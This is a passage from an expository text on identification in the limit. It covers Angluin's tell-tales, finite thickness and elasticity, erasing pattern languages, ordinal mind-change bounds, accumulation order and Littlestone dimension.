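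Since $M$ identifies $L_j$, the additions stop after finitely many steps, at a locking sequence $\sigma$. The printed strings are exactly those in $\sigma$, and they form a tell-tale for $L_j$. If some language $L'$ in the family were a proper subset of $L_j$ and contained all these strings, then $\sigma$ followed by a text for $L'$ would also be a text for $L'$. On that text, $M$ would keep guessing $L_j$ and fail to identify $L'$.

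**From tell-tales to a learner.** Let $S_n$ be the set of strings among the first $n$ examples, and let $T_j^n$ be the strings that the procedure prints for $L_j$ in its first $n$ steps. At step $n$, Angluin's learner works as follows:

1. Compute $T_0^n, T_1^n, \ldots, T_n^n$.
2. Output the smallest $j \leq n$ for which $T_j^n \subseteq S_n \subseteq L_j$.
3. If there is no such $j$, output 0.

The condition $S_n \subseteq L_j$ checks that the language fits the data, as enumeration does. The added condition $T_j^n \subseteq S_n$ prevents the learner from guessing $L_j$ until the known part of its tell-tale has appeared in the data.

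To see that the learner succeeds, let $j$ be the first position of the target. The tell-tale $T_j$ is a finite part of the target, so the text eventually presents all of it, and from then on $j$ always passes. It remains to show that each earlier position $k$ eventually fails for good. There are two cases:

- If the target has a string outside $L_k$, the text eventually presents it, and $L_k$ no longer fits the data.
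- If the target is a proper subset of $L_k$, then by the definition of a tell-tale it cannot contain all of $T_k$. Some string of $T_k$ never appears in the text. As soon as the procedure has printed that string, position $k$ fails.

The learner therefore outputs $j$ after finitely many steps and never changes its output again. Enumeration cannot handle a target that lies inside $L_k$.

### Why a procedure must be able to list the tell-tales

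A family of languages can have a tell-tale for every language and still not be identifiable by any computable learner. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) also credits this result to Angluin and says the learner needs access to a "tell-tale oracle".

An adaptation of the halting-problem argument from the previous section gives an example. Run the $n$-th computer program in stages, on more and more inputs for more and more steps. For each $n$, the family contains the infinite language

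$$P_n = \{a^n b,\ a^n b^2,\ a^n b^3, \ldots\}.$$

Whenever the program has halted on at least $m \geq 1$ inputs by stage $s$, the family also contains a finite language $Q_{n,m,s}$. This language contains the strings $a^n b, \ldots, a^n b^m$. If the program halts on a further input after stage $s$, it also contains $a^n c^t$, where $t$ is the first stage at which this happens. Membership is decidable, because running the program up to stage $t$ determines whether $a^n c^t$ is in the language.

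Every language here has a tell-tale. Each $Q_{n,m,s}$ is finite and so is its own tell-tale. For $P_n$ it depends on the program:

- If the program halts on infinitely many inputs, every $Q_{n,m,s}$ contains a string with a $c$. None of them is a subset of $P_n$, and any single string of $P_n$ is a tell-tale.
- If the program halts on exactly $w \geq 1$ inputs, the family contains the set $\{a^n b, \ldots, a^n b^w\}$. A tell-tale for $P_n$ then has to include a string with more than $w$ letters $b$, and one such string is enough.

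If a procedure could list these tell-tales, anyone who could solve the halting problem could tell when it had printed its last string for $P_n$ and find the largest number $d$ of letters $b$ in any string it printed. The program would then halt on finitely many inputs exactly when it halts on at most $d$ inputs. This leads to the same contradiction as in the previous section, so no such procedure exists and, by Angluin's theorem, no computable learner exists either.

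The obstacle disappears when the requirements on the learner are relaxed. According to Lange and colleagues, an indexed family whose languages all have tell-tales is always behaviourally correctly learnable if the learner may output arbitrary listing programs. If the learner need not be computable, the existence of tell-tales is enough for identification in the limit. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) restates that version in topological terms and adds that the class must be countable. This condition is needed because there are only countably many finite descriptions to choose from.

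### A worked example

Zeugmann and Lange also discuss a family that looks much like Gold's but is identifiable from text. It consists of the infinite language and all languages with a single string:

$$L_0 = \{a, a^2, a^3, \ldots\}, \qquad L_j = \{a^j\} \quad\text{for } j \geq 1.$$

For $L_j$ with $j \geq 1$, the set $T_j = \{a^j\}$ is a tell-tale. One string is not enough for $L_0$, because $\{a^j\}$ is itself a language of the family. Any two different strings are enough, since no single-string language contains both, so we can use $T_0 = \{a, aaa\}$.

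Now let the text begin $aaa, aaa, a$. The string $aaa$ belongs only to $L_0$ and $L_3$, so the learner can check these two directly, without having to limit its search to the first $n$ positions. Suppose also that the procedure prints each tell-tale at once.

| Example | Strings seen | Does $L_0$ pass? | Does $L_3$ pass? | Angluin's learner | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $aaa$ | $aaa$ | no, $a$ is missing | yes | $L_3$ | $L_0$ |
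| $aaa$ | $aaa$ | no, $a$ is missing | yes | $L_3$ | $L_0$ |
| $a$ | $aaa$, $a$ | yes | no, $a$ is not in $L_3$ | $L_0$ | $L_0$ |

Enumeration looks better on this text because it guesses $L_0$ from the start. But if the text had continued $aaa, aaa, aaa, \ldots$, the target would have been $L_3$, and enumeration would have guessed $L_0$ forever, while Angluin's learner would have been right throughout.

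Reordering the list does not help. Only finitely many languages can come before $L_0$ in any ordering, so infinitely many single-string languages come after it. A learner that uses enumeration never guesses these, because $L_0$ fits their data and comes first. Zeugmann and Lange point out that enumeration from text always fails when a family contains a language and infinitely many of its proper subsets. The sets of multiples are another such family, since the multiples of 1 include all the others. The learner that computes greatest common divisors succeeds on them because it does not work through a list.

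The choice of tell-tale can affect how quickly the learner converges. With $T_0 = \{a, aa\}$, $L_0$ would not pass until $aa$ arrived, even if the learner had already seen $a$ and $aaa$, which together rule out every single-string language. Zeugmann and Lange's own learner for this family avoids this delay by switching to $L_0$ at the second distinct string.

### Two quick tests

An indexed family of languages is identifiable from text if it has *finite thickness*, meaning that every string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. This condition often makes it unnecessary to work out a tell-tale for each language. The sets of positive multiples have finite thickness. The number 12, for instance, belongs only to the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The family in the worked example also has finite thickness, since $a^j$ belongs only to $L_0$ and $L_j$. Every finite indexed family has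 finite thickness too, and is therefore identifiable from text.

Finite thickness is sufficient because it guarantees that the following procedure for listing a tell-tale of $L_j$ eventually stops printing. The procedure first prints any string of $L_j$. It then searches for a language in the family that contains every string printed so far but lacks some string of $L_j$. Whenever it finds one, it prints the missing string and searches again. Only finitely many languages in the family contain the first string, and each new string excludes at least one of them, so the printing must end. Every language in the family that contains the printed strings then contains all of $L_j$, so none is a proper subset of $L_j$, and the printed strings form a tell-tale.

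The procedure also stops under a weaker condition. A family has *infinite elasticity* if there are endless sequences of strings $w_0, w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and of languages $K_1, K_2, K_3, \ldots$ in the family such that, for every $n \geq 1$,

$$\{w_0, \ldots, w_{n-1}\} \subseteq K_n \quad\text{and}\quad w_n \notin K_n.$$

A family of languages has *infinite elasticity* if there are infinite sequences of strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and languages L₁, L₂, … in the family such that each Lₙ contains w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ but not wₙ. Otherwise it has *finite elasticity*. Suppose an indexed family of nonempty recursive languages has finite elasticity, and let L be a language in it. A procedure can print one string of L, then repeatedly search for a language in the family that contains every string printed so far but lacks some string of L, and print that missing string. If the procedure printed strings forever, those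 strings and the languages that lacked them would give the family infinite elasticity. It therefore prints only finitely many strings, and no language in the family that contains them all is a proper subset of L. By Angluin's theorem, a family is identifiable from text if a procedure can list such a finite set for each of its languages, so this family is identifiable.

The procedure prints *characteristic sets*, which satisfy a stronger condition than tell-tales. A characteristic set for $L_j$ is a finite subset $S$ of $L_j$ such that every language in the family that contains $S$ also contains all of $L_j$. Lange and colleagues report that an indexed family is identifiable if every language in it has a characteristic set, even without a procedure for listing these sets. Each condition in the following table implies the ones below it. The examples, mostly from their survey, show that none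 of the implications can be reversed.

| Condition | A family that meets it but not the condition above |
|---|---|
| Finite thickness | (strongest condition) |
| Finite elasticity | All languages with exactly two strings |
| A characteristic set for every language | $\{a\}, \{a, aa\}, \{a, aa, aaa\}, \ldots$ |
| Tell-tales that a procedure can list | All languages obtained by removing one string from $\{a, aa, aaa, \ldots\}$ |

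Only the last condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a family that fails one of the quick tests may still be identifiable. The initial segments $\{a\}, \{a, aa\}, \ldots$ fail both tests, because $a$ belongs to all of them and the sequences $w_n = a^{n+1}$ and $K_n = \{a, \ldots, a^n\}$ show infinite elasticity. The family is still identifiable because each language in it is finite and can therefore serve as its own tell-tale.

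Finite elasticity is also useful for building larger classes. According to Lange and colleagues, Wright proved that for any fixed $k$, if a family has finite elasticity, so does the class of all unions of up to $k$ of its languages. The bound $k$ is essential. In the worked example, the unions of up to five languages form an identifiable class, but the class of all finite unions is not identifiable by Gold's theorem, because it contains every finite set of strings $a^j$ together with the infinite language $L_0$.

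### Pattern languages

Angluin's pattern languages are identifiable from text because the class has finite thickness. Each variable in a pattern must be replaced by a nonempty string, so a pattern is never longer than a string it produces. Over a finite alphabet, there are only finitely many patterns of any given length, up to renaming of variables. Each string therefore belongs to only finitely many pattern languages, as finite thickness requires.

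For the string 01 over the alphabet $\{0, 1\}$, the possible patterns are 01, $0x_0$, $x_0 1$, $x_0 x_1$ and $x_0$. The pattern $x_0 x_0$ is excluded because it requires the two halves of the string to be equal.

This settles whether a class can be identified, but not how efficiently. Reidenbach notes in *Discontinuities in pattern inference* that deciding whether a string belongs to a given pattern language is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. A learner that relies on this check may be very slow even on short examples.

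The argument no longer works if variables may also stand for the empty string. The string 01 then belongs to the languages of $x_0 01$, $x_0 x_0 01$, $x_0 x_0 x_0 01$ and so on, and finite thickness fails. Since finite thickness is not necessary, this leaves open whether these *erasing* pattern languages are identifiable. The question stood for many years, and the answer turned out to depend on the number of letters in the alphabet:

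| Letters in the alphabet | Are the erasing pattern languages identifiable from text? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Yes |
| 2, 3 or 4 | No |
| 5 or more, but finitely many | Left open by Reidenbach |
| Infinitely many | Yes |

Reidenbach proved the negative results by showing that some languages have no tell-tale. For any finite set of strings from such a language, another pattern, which he calls a *passe-partout*, produces all of those strings but only part of the language. If patterns consist only of variables, however, their erasing languages are identifiable for every alphabet size except two. For patterns in general, *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (Mousawi and Zilles, 2026) still lists non-learnability only for alphabets of size 2, 3 and 4.

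Mousawi and Zilles study a simpler kind of pattern in which the effect of the alphabet is easier to see. The strings that replace repeated occurrences of a variable need only have the same length, and they may be empty. The authors' main example is the pattern $x_1\,aa\,x_1x_2x_2\,b\,x_3$. A word belongs to its language $L$ if someone can cut it into

$$u_1\; aa\; u_2\; b\; u_3$$

so that $u_2$ is at least as long as $u_1$ and the difference in length is even. For each $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, another pattern produces the language $L_t$ of words that have such a cut in which, in addition, $u_2$ is at most $2t+1$ times as long as $u_1$.

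Every word of $L$ belongs to some $L_t$. The extra condition rules out any cut in which $u_1$ is empty and $u_2$ is not, but over the alphabet $\{a, b\}$ a word with such a cut always has another that is allowed. If $u_2$ begins with $b$, that $b$ can serve as the fixed letter, which leaves $u_2$ empty. If $u_2$ begins with $a$, the pair $aa$ can shift one place to the right, so that $u_1$ becomes $a$. For example, $aaabb$ has the cut $aa \cdot ab \cdot b$ with $u_1$ empty and $u_2 = ab$, but also the cut $a \cdot aa \cdot b \cdot b$ with $u_1 = a$ and $u_2 = b$, which puts it in $L_0$.

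Mousawi and Zilles prove that $L$ is the union of an infinite chain of languages $L_0 \subsetneq L_1 \subsetneq L_2 \subsetneq \cdots$. Any finite subset of $L$ therefore lies in some $L_t$, so $L$ has no tell-tale and the class is not identifiable. In Gold's example, too, an infinite language is the union of an infinite chain of smaller ones.

The trick fails with a third letter. The word $aaccb$ belongs to $L$, but its only cut has $u_1$ empty and $u_2 = cc$, so it belongs to no $L_t$. The class was already known to be identifiable for alphabets of at least three letters. Mousawi and Zilles show that it is also identifiable over two letters if the fixed letters divide each pattern into at most two blocks of variables, whereas the pattern in their example has three blocks.

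Something similar happens with a restricted form of regular expression that has letters, concatenation and repetition but no way to express alternatives. Lange and colleagues report that the class has finite thickness if every repeated part must occur at least once. If repeated parts may be absent, the class is identifiable over a single letter but not over an alphabet of two or more. Allowing repeated parts to be absent can therefore make a class unlearnable, so this detail deserves attention when specifying a class.

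### Positive data never refute a hypothesis that is too large

All these negative results come from overgeneralisation. A text eventually refutes a hypothesis that lacks some string of the target, but never one that contains the whole target and more. The learner has to avoid overgeneral hypotheses, or find some reason other than the data to give them up.

One remedy, which linguists and learning theorists have called the *subset principle*, is to always guess the smallest language that fits the data. Lange and colleagues comment that this is "easier said than done", and the earlier examples show two ways it can fail. In Gold's family, the smallest language that fits the data is always the initial segment up to the longest string seen, so a learner that follows the principle never reaches the infinite language. In the class of $\mathbb{N}$ and the sets $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$, no smallest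 language exists. After the examples 1, 2 and 3, the sets that lack 4, 5, 6 and so on all fit, and none of them contains another.

Tell-tales specify the evidence a learner needs before it guesses a larger language, but Angluin's learner can still overgeneralise temporarily. If the procedure has printed only part of a tell-tale, the learner may guess a language that is too large, then withdraw the guess when the procedure prints another string of the tell-tale that has not appeared in the text. The withdrawn hypothesis still fits all the data, and the learner drops it because of this computation rather than a new example. Lange and colleagues report that for some identifiable families, every computable learner must sometimes overgeneralise.

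Shafer concludes from Angluin's theorem that overgeneralisation is essentially the only obstacle to identification. This is right for learners with unlimited computing power, but computable learners can also have difficulty computing the tell-tales, as they do for the family of languages $P_n$ and $Q_{n,m,s}$, where every language has one.

Gold's theorem shows that whether a language can be identified depends on the range of candidates as much as on the data. For example, a text for $\{a, aa, aaa, \ldots\}$ is enough to identify that language when the alternatives are single strings, but not when they are its initial segments. If an application cannot exclude the alternatives that prevent identification, the analyst has to change the data or the goal. One solution is to use labelled examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) mentions others, such as accepting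 a short list of guesses or showing the learner how a machine processes each string. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, discuss the easier goal of generating new strings without identifying the language. Gold's theorem is also sometimes taken to show that learning from examples requires innate knowledge of the possible languages, but Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what it implies for children.

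## Counting the mind changes a problem requires

If a class is identifiable, an analyst may also want to know how often the learner must revise its hypothesis. A *mind change* is a step at which the learner replaces one hypothesis with a different one, so moving from "?" to a first hypothesis does not count. A learner identifies a class *with at most $k$ mind changes* if it identifies the class in the limit and makes at most $k$ mind changes on every text for every language in the class. Zeugmann and Lange credit Barzdin and Freivalds with introducing this measure of efficiency in 1972.

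With $k = 0$, the definition is the same as finite identification. The learner that chooses between the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 2 makes at most one mind change. No learner can identify both languages without any mind changes, because the multiples of 4 are a proper subset of the multiples of 2.

### Each extra mind change makes more classes learnable

To identify any set of between one and $n$ natural numbers, a learner can guess the set of numbers it has seen so far. Its first guess has one element, every mind change adds an element, and no guess has more than $n$ elements, so it makes at most $n-1$ mind changes.

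No learner can guarantee fewer than $n-1$ mind changes. As in the argument for Gold's theorem, an adversary can keep presenting 0 until the learner guesses $\{0\}$, then 1 until it guesses $\{0,1\}$, and so on up to $n-1$. The learner has then guessed $n$ different sets, which takes at least $n-1$ mind changes. The class of sets with one to $n$ elements is therefore learnable with $n-1$ mind changes but not with $n-2$. Since this holds for every $n \geq 2$, each extra mind change makes new classes learnable. Labelled examples would not help, because the adversary could label every new number "out" until the learner guessed the current set, and then label the next number "in".

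By the same argument, any chain of languages $L_1 \subsetneq L_2 \subsetneq \cdots \subsetneq L_n$ in a class forces at least $n-1$ mind changes from text. If a class contains chains of every finite length, no fixed number of mind changes is enough. The sets of positive multiples form such a class. The multiples of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are a chain of five languages that forces four mind changes, and higher powers of 2 give longer chains.

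### Ordinal bounds

No fixed number of mind changes is enough for the sets of multiples, but the first example sets a limit. Suppose a learner always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, and the first example is 12. Each later guess must be the multiples of a divisor of 12, and each mind change removes at least one prime factor from that divisor. Since $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$, the learner can change its mind at most three times after the first example.

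In 1993, Rusins Freivalds and Carl Smith introduced the use of ordinal numbers to express such limits. The ordinals extend the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes $\omega$, the first ordinal greater than every natural number, then $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on, then $\omega \cdot 2$, and much later $\omega^2$. A learner has the *mind-change bound* $\alpha$ on a class if it can keep a counter that starts at $\alpha$, never rises, and falls at every mind change. If $\alpha$ is a natural number, this is the earlier definition. If $\alpha$ is $\omega$, the counter can only fall to a natural number. The learner must choose that number by its first mind change, but it can look at some data before choosing.

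For example, take all non-empty finite sets $L$ of natural numbers with at most $\min(L)+1$ elements, where $\min(L)$ is the smallest element. No fixed number of mind changes is enough, because for every $k$ the sets $\{k\}, \{k,k+1\}, \ldots, \{k,\ldots,2k\}$ all belong to the class and force $k$ mind changes. But if the first example is 7, the smallest element of the target is at most 7, so the target has at most eight elements. A learner that guesses the set $S$ of numbers seen so far then has at most seven mind changes left. In general, its counter can show

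$$\min(S) + 1 - |S|.$$

Each new number increases $|S|$ by one and cannot increase $\min(S)$, so the counter falls at every mind change.

| Example | Hypothesis | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | ? | $\omega$ |
| 7 | $\{7\}$ | 7 |
| 3 | $\{3,7\}$ | 2 |
| 10 | $\{3,7,10\}$ | 1 |
| 3 | $\{3,7,10\}$ | 1 |
| 5 | $\{3,5,7,10\}$ | 0 |

The bound for this class is exactly $\omega$, since every smaller ordinal is a natural number. When 3 arrives, the learner can tell that the target has at most four elements, so the counter drops by five even though the learner changes its mind only once.

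Larger ordinals allow the learner to revise its limit on mind changes. With $\omega + 2$, it can make two mind changes before it has to set a limit on further ones at the third. With $\omega \cdot 2$, it can set a limit, use up that many mind changes, and then set a second limit. With $\omega^2$, it can wait for data before deciding how many limits it will set.

### Which classes have an ordinal bound

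The class of all finite sets of natural numbers is identifiable, but no ordinal bounds the mind changes it requires. The adversary can keep presenting new numbers forever, and the data so far always fit some finite set, so the counter's rules apply at every step. The counter would have to decrease infinitely often, which is impossible because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

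The learner that lists what it has seen nevertheless makes only finitely many mind changes on each finite set. *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* (2015) bounds the number of mind changes by the number of elements in the target, and uses the class of finite sets to illustrate a different measure, in which the number of mind changes may grow only polynomially with the target's index. A bound that depends on the target is useful for comparing targets, but the learner cannot announce it in advance. If the target may be any finite set and the first example is 7, that example gives no information about how many more elements will follow.

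Ambainis (1997), in *Inductive Inference and Constructive Ordinals*, proved that a learner can have an ordinal counter exactly when it makes finitely many mind changes on every text, including texts for languages outside the class. This is the condition for the confident learners described earlier. One direction follows because ordinals cannot decrease forever. For the other, Ambainis arranges the finite data sequences at which the learner changes its mind in a tree, with each sequence above its extensions. An infinite path would give a text with infinitely many mind changes, so no such path exists. Each sequence can therefore be given an ordinal larger than those of all the sequences below it, and the counter can show the ordinal of the learner's latest mind change.

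The theorem helps show which classes have a bound. Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999), in *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification*, showed that an indexed family has a bound if it has finite elasticity and can be identified by a conservative learner, one that keeps its hypothesis until the data contradict it. Finite thickness also guarantees a bound. However, Ambainis notes that the bound for families with finite thickness can be arbitrarily large, even when a learner can identify them with hypotheses that only grow.

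### Unions of pattern languages

The pattern languages have the mind-change bound $\omega$ when the learner reads a text. After the first string, only finitely many of them remain possible, so a learner that never returns to a rejected language can set its counter to the number that remain. No fixed number of mind changes is enough for the whole class, because the patterns $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on describe ever smaller languages, which form chains of every finite length.

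The number that replaces $\omega$ can be hard to calculate. Luo (2005), in *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern*, defines the *inclusion depth* of a pattern as the number of steps in the longest chain from the language of $x_1$ down to the language of that pattern. For $0x_11$ over the alphabet $\{0,1\}$, the depth is 4:

$$L(x_1) \supset L(x_1x_2) \supset L(x_11) \supset L(x_1x_21) \supset L(0x_11).$$

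If a text begins with 001 and 011, all five languages are still possible, so an adversary can force four mind changes from there. Luo conjectured that the depth of any pattern $p$ is $2|p| - v - 1$, where $|p|$ is its length and $v$ is the number of different variables. For $0x_11$, this gives $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$. An exhaustive computer search found no counterexample among patterns of length 7 or less. A general proof is difficult partly because no algorithm can decide whether one pattern language contains another.

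Learning unions of pattern languages requires larger ordinals. Jain and Sharma had earlier shown that $\omega^n$ is the smallest bound for learning unions of up to $n$ pattern languages from text, according to the conference version of the work on ordinal complexity (Ambainis, Jain and Sharma, 1997). Ambainis and colleagues proved a much smaller bound for learning from labelled examples.

| Largest number of patterns in the union | Bound from text | Bound from labelled examples |
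|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\omega$ | 0 |
| 2 | $\omega^2$ | $\omega$ |
| 3 | $\omega^3$ | $\omega \cdot 2$ |
| $n+1$ | $\omega^{n+1}$ | $\omega \cdot n$ |

In the proof for labelled examples, the learner tries small unions first. Suppose the target is a union of at most two pattern languages. As long as some single pattern fits the data, the learner considers only single patterns. Only finitely many patterns produce the first positive example, so the learner can output "?" until one remains, and then guess it. If later data refute that guess, no single pattern fits, and the learner moves to pairs. Each pattern in a fitting pair must produce at least one of the positive examples, since otherwise the other pattern would fit on its own. Only finitely many patterns produce any of these examples, so only finitely many pairs fit. If there are 50, the learner sets its counter to 49 and guesses them in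 turn, dropping each pair when the data refute it.

For unions of up to three patterns, the learner may have to do this again with triples, which accounts for the bound $\omega \cdot 2$. The argument depends on negative examples, because a text would never refute a single pattern or a pair that covered too much. Ambainis left open whether a bound smaller than $\omega \cdot n$ is possible from labelled examples.

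### Finding the bound without designing a learner

Luo and Schulte showed in *Mind Change Efficient Learning* how to find the smallest possible mind change bound from the class, using a concept that Georg Cantor introduced in topology. A language $L$ in a class is *isolated* if it has a finite subset that no other language in the class contains. Once the strings in that subset have appeared, the target must be $L$. Isolation is a stronger requirement than having a tell-tale, which only rules out proper subsets of $L$.

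We first remove all the isolated languages from the class. This may isolate some of the remaining languages, so we remove those in a second round, and continue. If languages remain after infinitely many rounds, we go on with rounds numbered $\omega$, $\omega+1$ and so on. The *accumulation order* of a language is the number of rounds it survives, and the accumulation order of the class is the least upper bound of its languages' orders.

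**Theorem (Luo and Schulte).** Some learner, not necessarily computable, identifies the class with mind-change bound $\alpha$ if and only if the class has accumulation order at most $\alpha$.

For the sets with one to three elements, the first round removes the three-element sets, since no other set in the class contains all the elements of any of them. The second round removes the two-element sets, and the third removes the one-element sets. The one-element sets survive two rounds, so the bound is 2, as before. For the sets of multiples, the first round removes only the multiples of 1, because no other set in the class contains 1. The second removes the multiples of each prime number. The multiples of 12 survive three rounds, one for each factor in 2 × 2 × 3, and the class has order $\omega$. In the class of all finite sets, every finite set is a subset of infinitely many others, so no set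 is isolated and the first round removes nothing. The class therefore has no accumulation order and no bound.

An adversary argument proves the theorem's lower bound. If $L$ survives $r$ rounds, with $r \geq 1$ finite, every finite part of $L$ also lies in another language that survives at least $r-1$ rounds. The adversary presents a text for $L$ until the learner guesses $L$, then continues with a text for that other language, which forces a mind change. Repeating this forces $r$ mind changes in all. To achieve the bound, a learner can wait until one of the languages that fit the data has a higher accumulation order than all the others, guess that language, and keep the guess until a different language meets this condition.

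Accumulation order can be higher than one would expect from chains of subsets. Suppose a class consists of the set of even numbers and, for every $n$, the set $\{0, 2, \ldots, 2n\} \cup \{2n+1\}$. No language in the class is a subset of another, but the set of even numbers survives the first round because every finite set of even numbers is also contained in one of the other sets. A learner that sees only even numbers must eventually guess the set of even numbers, and an odd number may still appear after that, so the class needs one mind change.

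The theorem also applies to a problem in particle physics. If vectors represent the observed reactions between particles, finding the conservation laws amounts to identifying a linear subspace. In a $d$-dimensional space, a learner can guess the smallest subspace that contains all the vectors seen so far. Each mind change raises the dimension by at least one, so the learner makes at most $d$ mind changes, and the accumulation order shows that no learner can guarantee fewer. Luo and Schulte report that the theories physicists have accepted appear to match this learner's output.

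According to Luo and Schulte, every class without a topological accumulation order has infinite elasticity. Finite elasticity therefore guarantees a mind-change bound when the learner need not be computable. For computable learners, Ambainis could prove this only with a further condition, such as conservative learning.

### Learners that stay optimal as data arrive

A learner can have the best possible bound for the whole problem and still waste mind changes later on. In the class of sets with at most $\min(L)+1$ elements, a learner that first saw 7 could make a hundred pointless guesses before it began to list the data. Its counter would fall from $\omega$ to 107 instead of 7, but its bound for the class would still be $\omega$, which is the best possible. Luo and Schulte define a *uniformly mind-change optimal* learner, which must also achieve the best bound for the problem that remains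 after the data seen so far. They require this only at steps where the learner's hypothesis fits the data, since a learner that still holds a refuted hypothesis may need one extra mind change to replace it.

They prove that such a learner must keep any hypothesis that fits the data at least until the accumulation order of the remaining languages falls. When it guesses a language that fits, that language must have a higher accumulation order than every other remaining language. If two languages tie for the highest order, the learner has to wait.

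An algorithm by Angluin for patterns with a single variable $x$ does not meet this condition. It guesses a pattern whose language fits the data and contains no smaller one that also fits. If several patterns of the same length qualify, it chooses one arbitrarily. Suppose the text begins 10, 00, 11:

| Example | Patterns that fit all data so far | Angluin's algorithm | Optimal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
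| 10 | $1x$, $x0$, $x$ | $1x$ | ? |
| 00 | $x0$, $x$ | $x0$ | $x0$ |
| 11 | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |

After the first example, $1x$ and $x0$ both have order 1 and $x$ has order 0. Angluin's algorithm chooses between the tied patterns and makes two mind changes, while the optimal learner waits for the second example and makes one. But if the target had been $1x$, Angluin's algorithm could have been right from the first example, while the optimal learner would have had no answer until a later example ruled out one of the tied patterns. An application that needs a usable hypothesis at every step may therefore do better with a learner that makes more mind changes.

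### Prediction mistakes

A learner that has to predict cannot reduce its errors by waiting. In the usual model of online prediction, the learner receives a string, predicts whether it belongs to the target, and then sees the correct label. Each wrong prediction is a *mistake*. Suppose the candidates are the million languages $\{0\}, \{1\}, \ldots, \{999{,}999\}$, the target is the last one, and the numbers arrive in increasing order. Identification by enumeration guesses $\{0\}$, then $\{1\}$, and so on, and makes 999,999 mind changes. If it uses its current guess to predict each label, it also makes 999,999 mistakes.

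The *halving* method predicts by majority vote among the candidates that still fit the data. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out. After $m$ mistakes, at most $1{,}000{,}000/2^m$ candidates remain, and since the target is always one of them, $m$ can be at most 19. This limit holds for any million candidate languages and any order of examples.

With labelled examples, a learner that may output "?" can wait until only one of the million candidates remains, and then guess it without changing its mind. The problem therefore requires no mind changes, and the 999,999 are due to enumeration. The number of mistakes is a better measure when the learner has to act on every example.

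Halving does not work directly on an infinite list, because a majority of infinitely many candidates has no clear meaning. Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), in *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, took up prediction in this setting, and Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, explain the solution. The learner gives the $n$-th candidate a weight $p_n$, with all weights adding up to 1, and predicts the value with the greatest total weight behind it. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The target's own weight always remains, so the number of mistakes on the $n$-th candidate is at most

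$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p_n}.$$

For example, with $p_n = 1/(n(n+1))$, the limit on mistakes for the millionth candidate is 39. Weights that fall more slowly bring this limit close to $\log_2 n$.

Freivalds and colleagues also relate mistakes to mind changes when a learner receives the values $f(0), f(1), f(2), \ldots$ of an unknown function in order. The learner can use a predictor to build its hypothesis, a program that outputs the values seen so far and then predicts each later value as if its earlier predictions were correct. The learner needs to replace this program only after a mistake, so it makes no more mind changes than the predictor makes mistakes. Conversely, if a learner's hypotheses always fit the data, predicting with them causes at most one mistake per mind change.

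The low numbers depend on letting the learner output any correct program, because a weighted vote usually does not correspond to a single item on the list. If the learner has to output the target's position on the list, Freivalds and colleagues show that for some lists every computable learner needs a number of mind changes proportional to $n$, so enumeration is close to the best possible. But if a procedure can decide whether two positions on the list hold the same function, the number of mind changes can grow as slowly as one likes. The learner takes a large block of the list at once and waits until the data leave at most one function in it, so it needs only about one mind change per block. Here too, waiting lowers the number of mind changes without reducing the amount of data needed.

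Finite automata with outputs show how large the saving in mistakes can be. For automata with $k$ states and $a$ input symbols, the best strategy makes about $(a-1)k\log_2 k$ mistakes in the worst case when $k$ is large. Exhaustive search through the automata gives a bound of the order of $k^k$ mistakes. With two input symbols and 100 states, the two formulas give about 660 and $10^{200}$ respectively.

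### Littlestone dimension

The limit of $\log_2 N$ mistakes for $N$ candidates can be far higher than necessary. For the million languages with one number each, a learner that predicts "out" until its first mistake makes at most one, because that mistake reveals the target. The fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee for a class is the class's *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988.

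A *Littlestone tree* of depth $d$ is a complete binary tree with $d$ levels of questions. Each question is whether a particular string belongs to the target, and its two branches are the answers "in" and "out". For every path from top to bottom, some language in the class must agree with all the answers along it. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the greatest depth of such a tree, or infinite if there is no greatest depth.

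For example, let the class contain the eight sets $\{x \geq 1 : x \leq z\}$ for $z = 0, 1, \ldots, 7$. The first question is whether 4 belongs to the target. The next is about 6 if the answer is "in" and about 2 if it is "out", and the last is about an odd number. Each of the eight paths corresponds to one value of $z$, so the tree has depth 3. A deeper tree would need at least 16 languages, and the class has only eight, so the dimension is 3.

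An adversary can force $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the dimension, by following a tree from the top and always giving the answer that the learner did not predict. Some language in the class is still consistent with all the answers. To make no more than $d$ mistakes, the learner divides the remaining languages into those that contain the current string and those that do not. The two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because placing the current string above their trees would give a tree of depth $d+1$. The learner predicts the label of the group with the higher dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the other group remains, and its dimension is at most $d-1$. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

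As with tell-tales, this method may not be computable. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) cites a class of dimension 1 for which no computable learner keeps the number of mistakes finite.

### Finitely many mistakes without a fixed limit

A class with infinite Littlestone dimension may still allow a learner to make only finitely many mistakes on every sequence of examples. One such class consists of the sets $\{x \geq 1 : x \leq z\}$ for all natural numbers $z$. It shatters trees of every finite depth, so no fixed number bounds the mistakes on all sequences. A learner can predict "in" until its first mistake. If that mistake occurs at 1,000, then $z < 1{,}000$. This leaves 1,000 candidates, and the halving algorithm makes at most nine further mistakes on them. The first mistake therefore sets a finite bound on the remaining ones, just as an ordinal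 counter that starts at $\omega$ falls to a natural number at its first decrease.

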